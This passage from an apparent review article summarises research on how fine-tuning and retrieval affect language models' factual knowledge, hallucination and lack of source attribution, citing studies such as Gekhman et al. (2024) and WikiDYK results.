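| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training, with retrieved articles | 25.9 | 21.0 | 40.9 |

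Training on plain text gave Llama practically no new facts that it could use in an answer, and made it worse at older questions. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can answer almost no questions about facts that appear in only one wording in their training data. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason, since even Flan-T5 could hold over a thousand times as much, assuming two bits per parameter and 100 bits per fact.

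Zhang and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's much better result to its design, which lets it use the words on both sides of a gap. But a difference in training may also have contributed, because they trained all of Flan-T5's parameters but only a small set of added ones in the eight-billion-parameter Llama. Neither model could combine the new facts with older knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier work on editing, where accuracy fell from nearly 90% on single facts to below 15% on questions that required two.

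Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions whose answers it had already stored, and this increase was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

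Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it stored in pre-training, and that training it on answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. They tested only one model on short factual questions, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or kinds of questions.

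### Missing sources and the limits of retrieval

A model's parameters contain no record of which documents a fact came from. Razniewski and colleagues guessed that GPT-3's answer "Warrington" came from reports about a plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace, but they could not confirm it. Correct answers need sources too. A reader who knows that Turing was gay may be puzzled to learn that he was once engaged to Joan Clarke, and a source would settle the matter. The *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026) still lists language models' lack of sources among the reasons for building knowledge bases.

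With retrieval, readers can check the source document and editors can correct it without changing the model's parameters. In the WikiDYK test, retrieved Wikipedia articles helped Llama more than any of the training methods, especially on combined questions. But Llama still missed about three quarters of the direct questions, even though the collection included the source articles for the facts. Its accuracy on older knowledge also fell from 58.5% to 40.9%, so the retrieved articles must often have been a distraction.

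Veseli and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested GPT-3 on facts already in Wikidata and added the top web result for each question to the prompt. Hardly any of its answers met the 90% precision standard with the web text, because misleading snippets led the model to assign high confidence to wrong answers.

A retrieved document can also be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old passages made models more likely to give outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before Vietnam's reform together with passages from after it. Small models without stored knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models with that knowledge. The knowledge may have helped those five use the right passage, but they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

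Even a current source helps only if the model reports it correctly. Models with web search often failed to do this on HalluHard's questions about medical guidelines.
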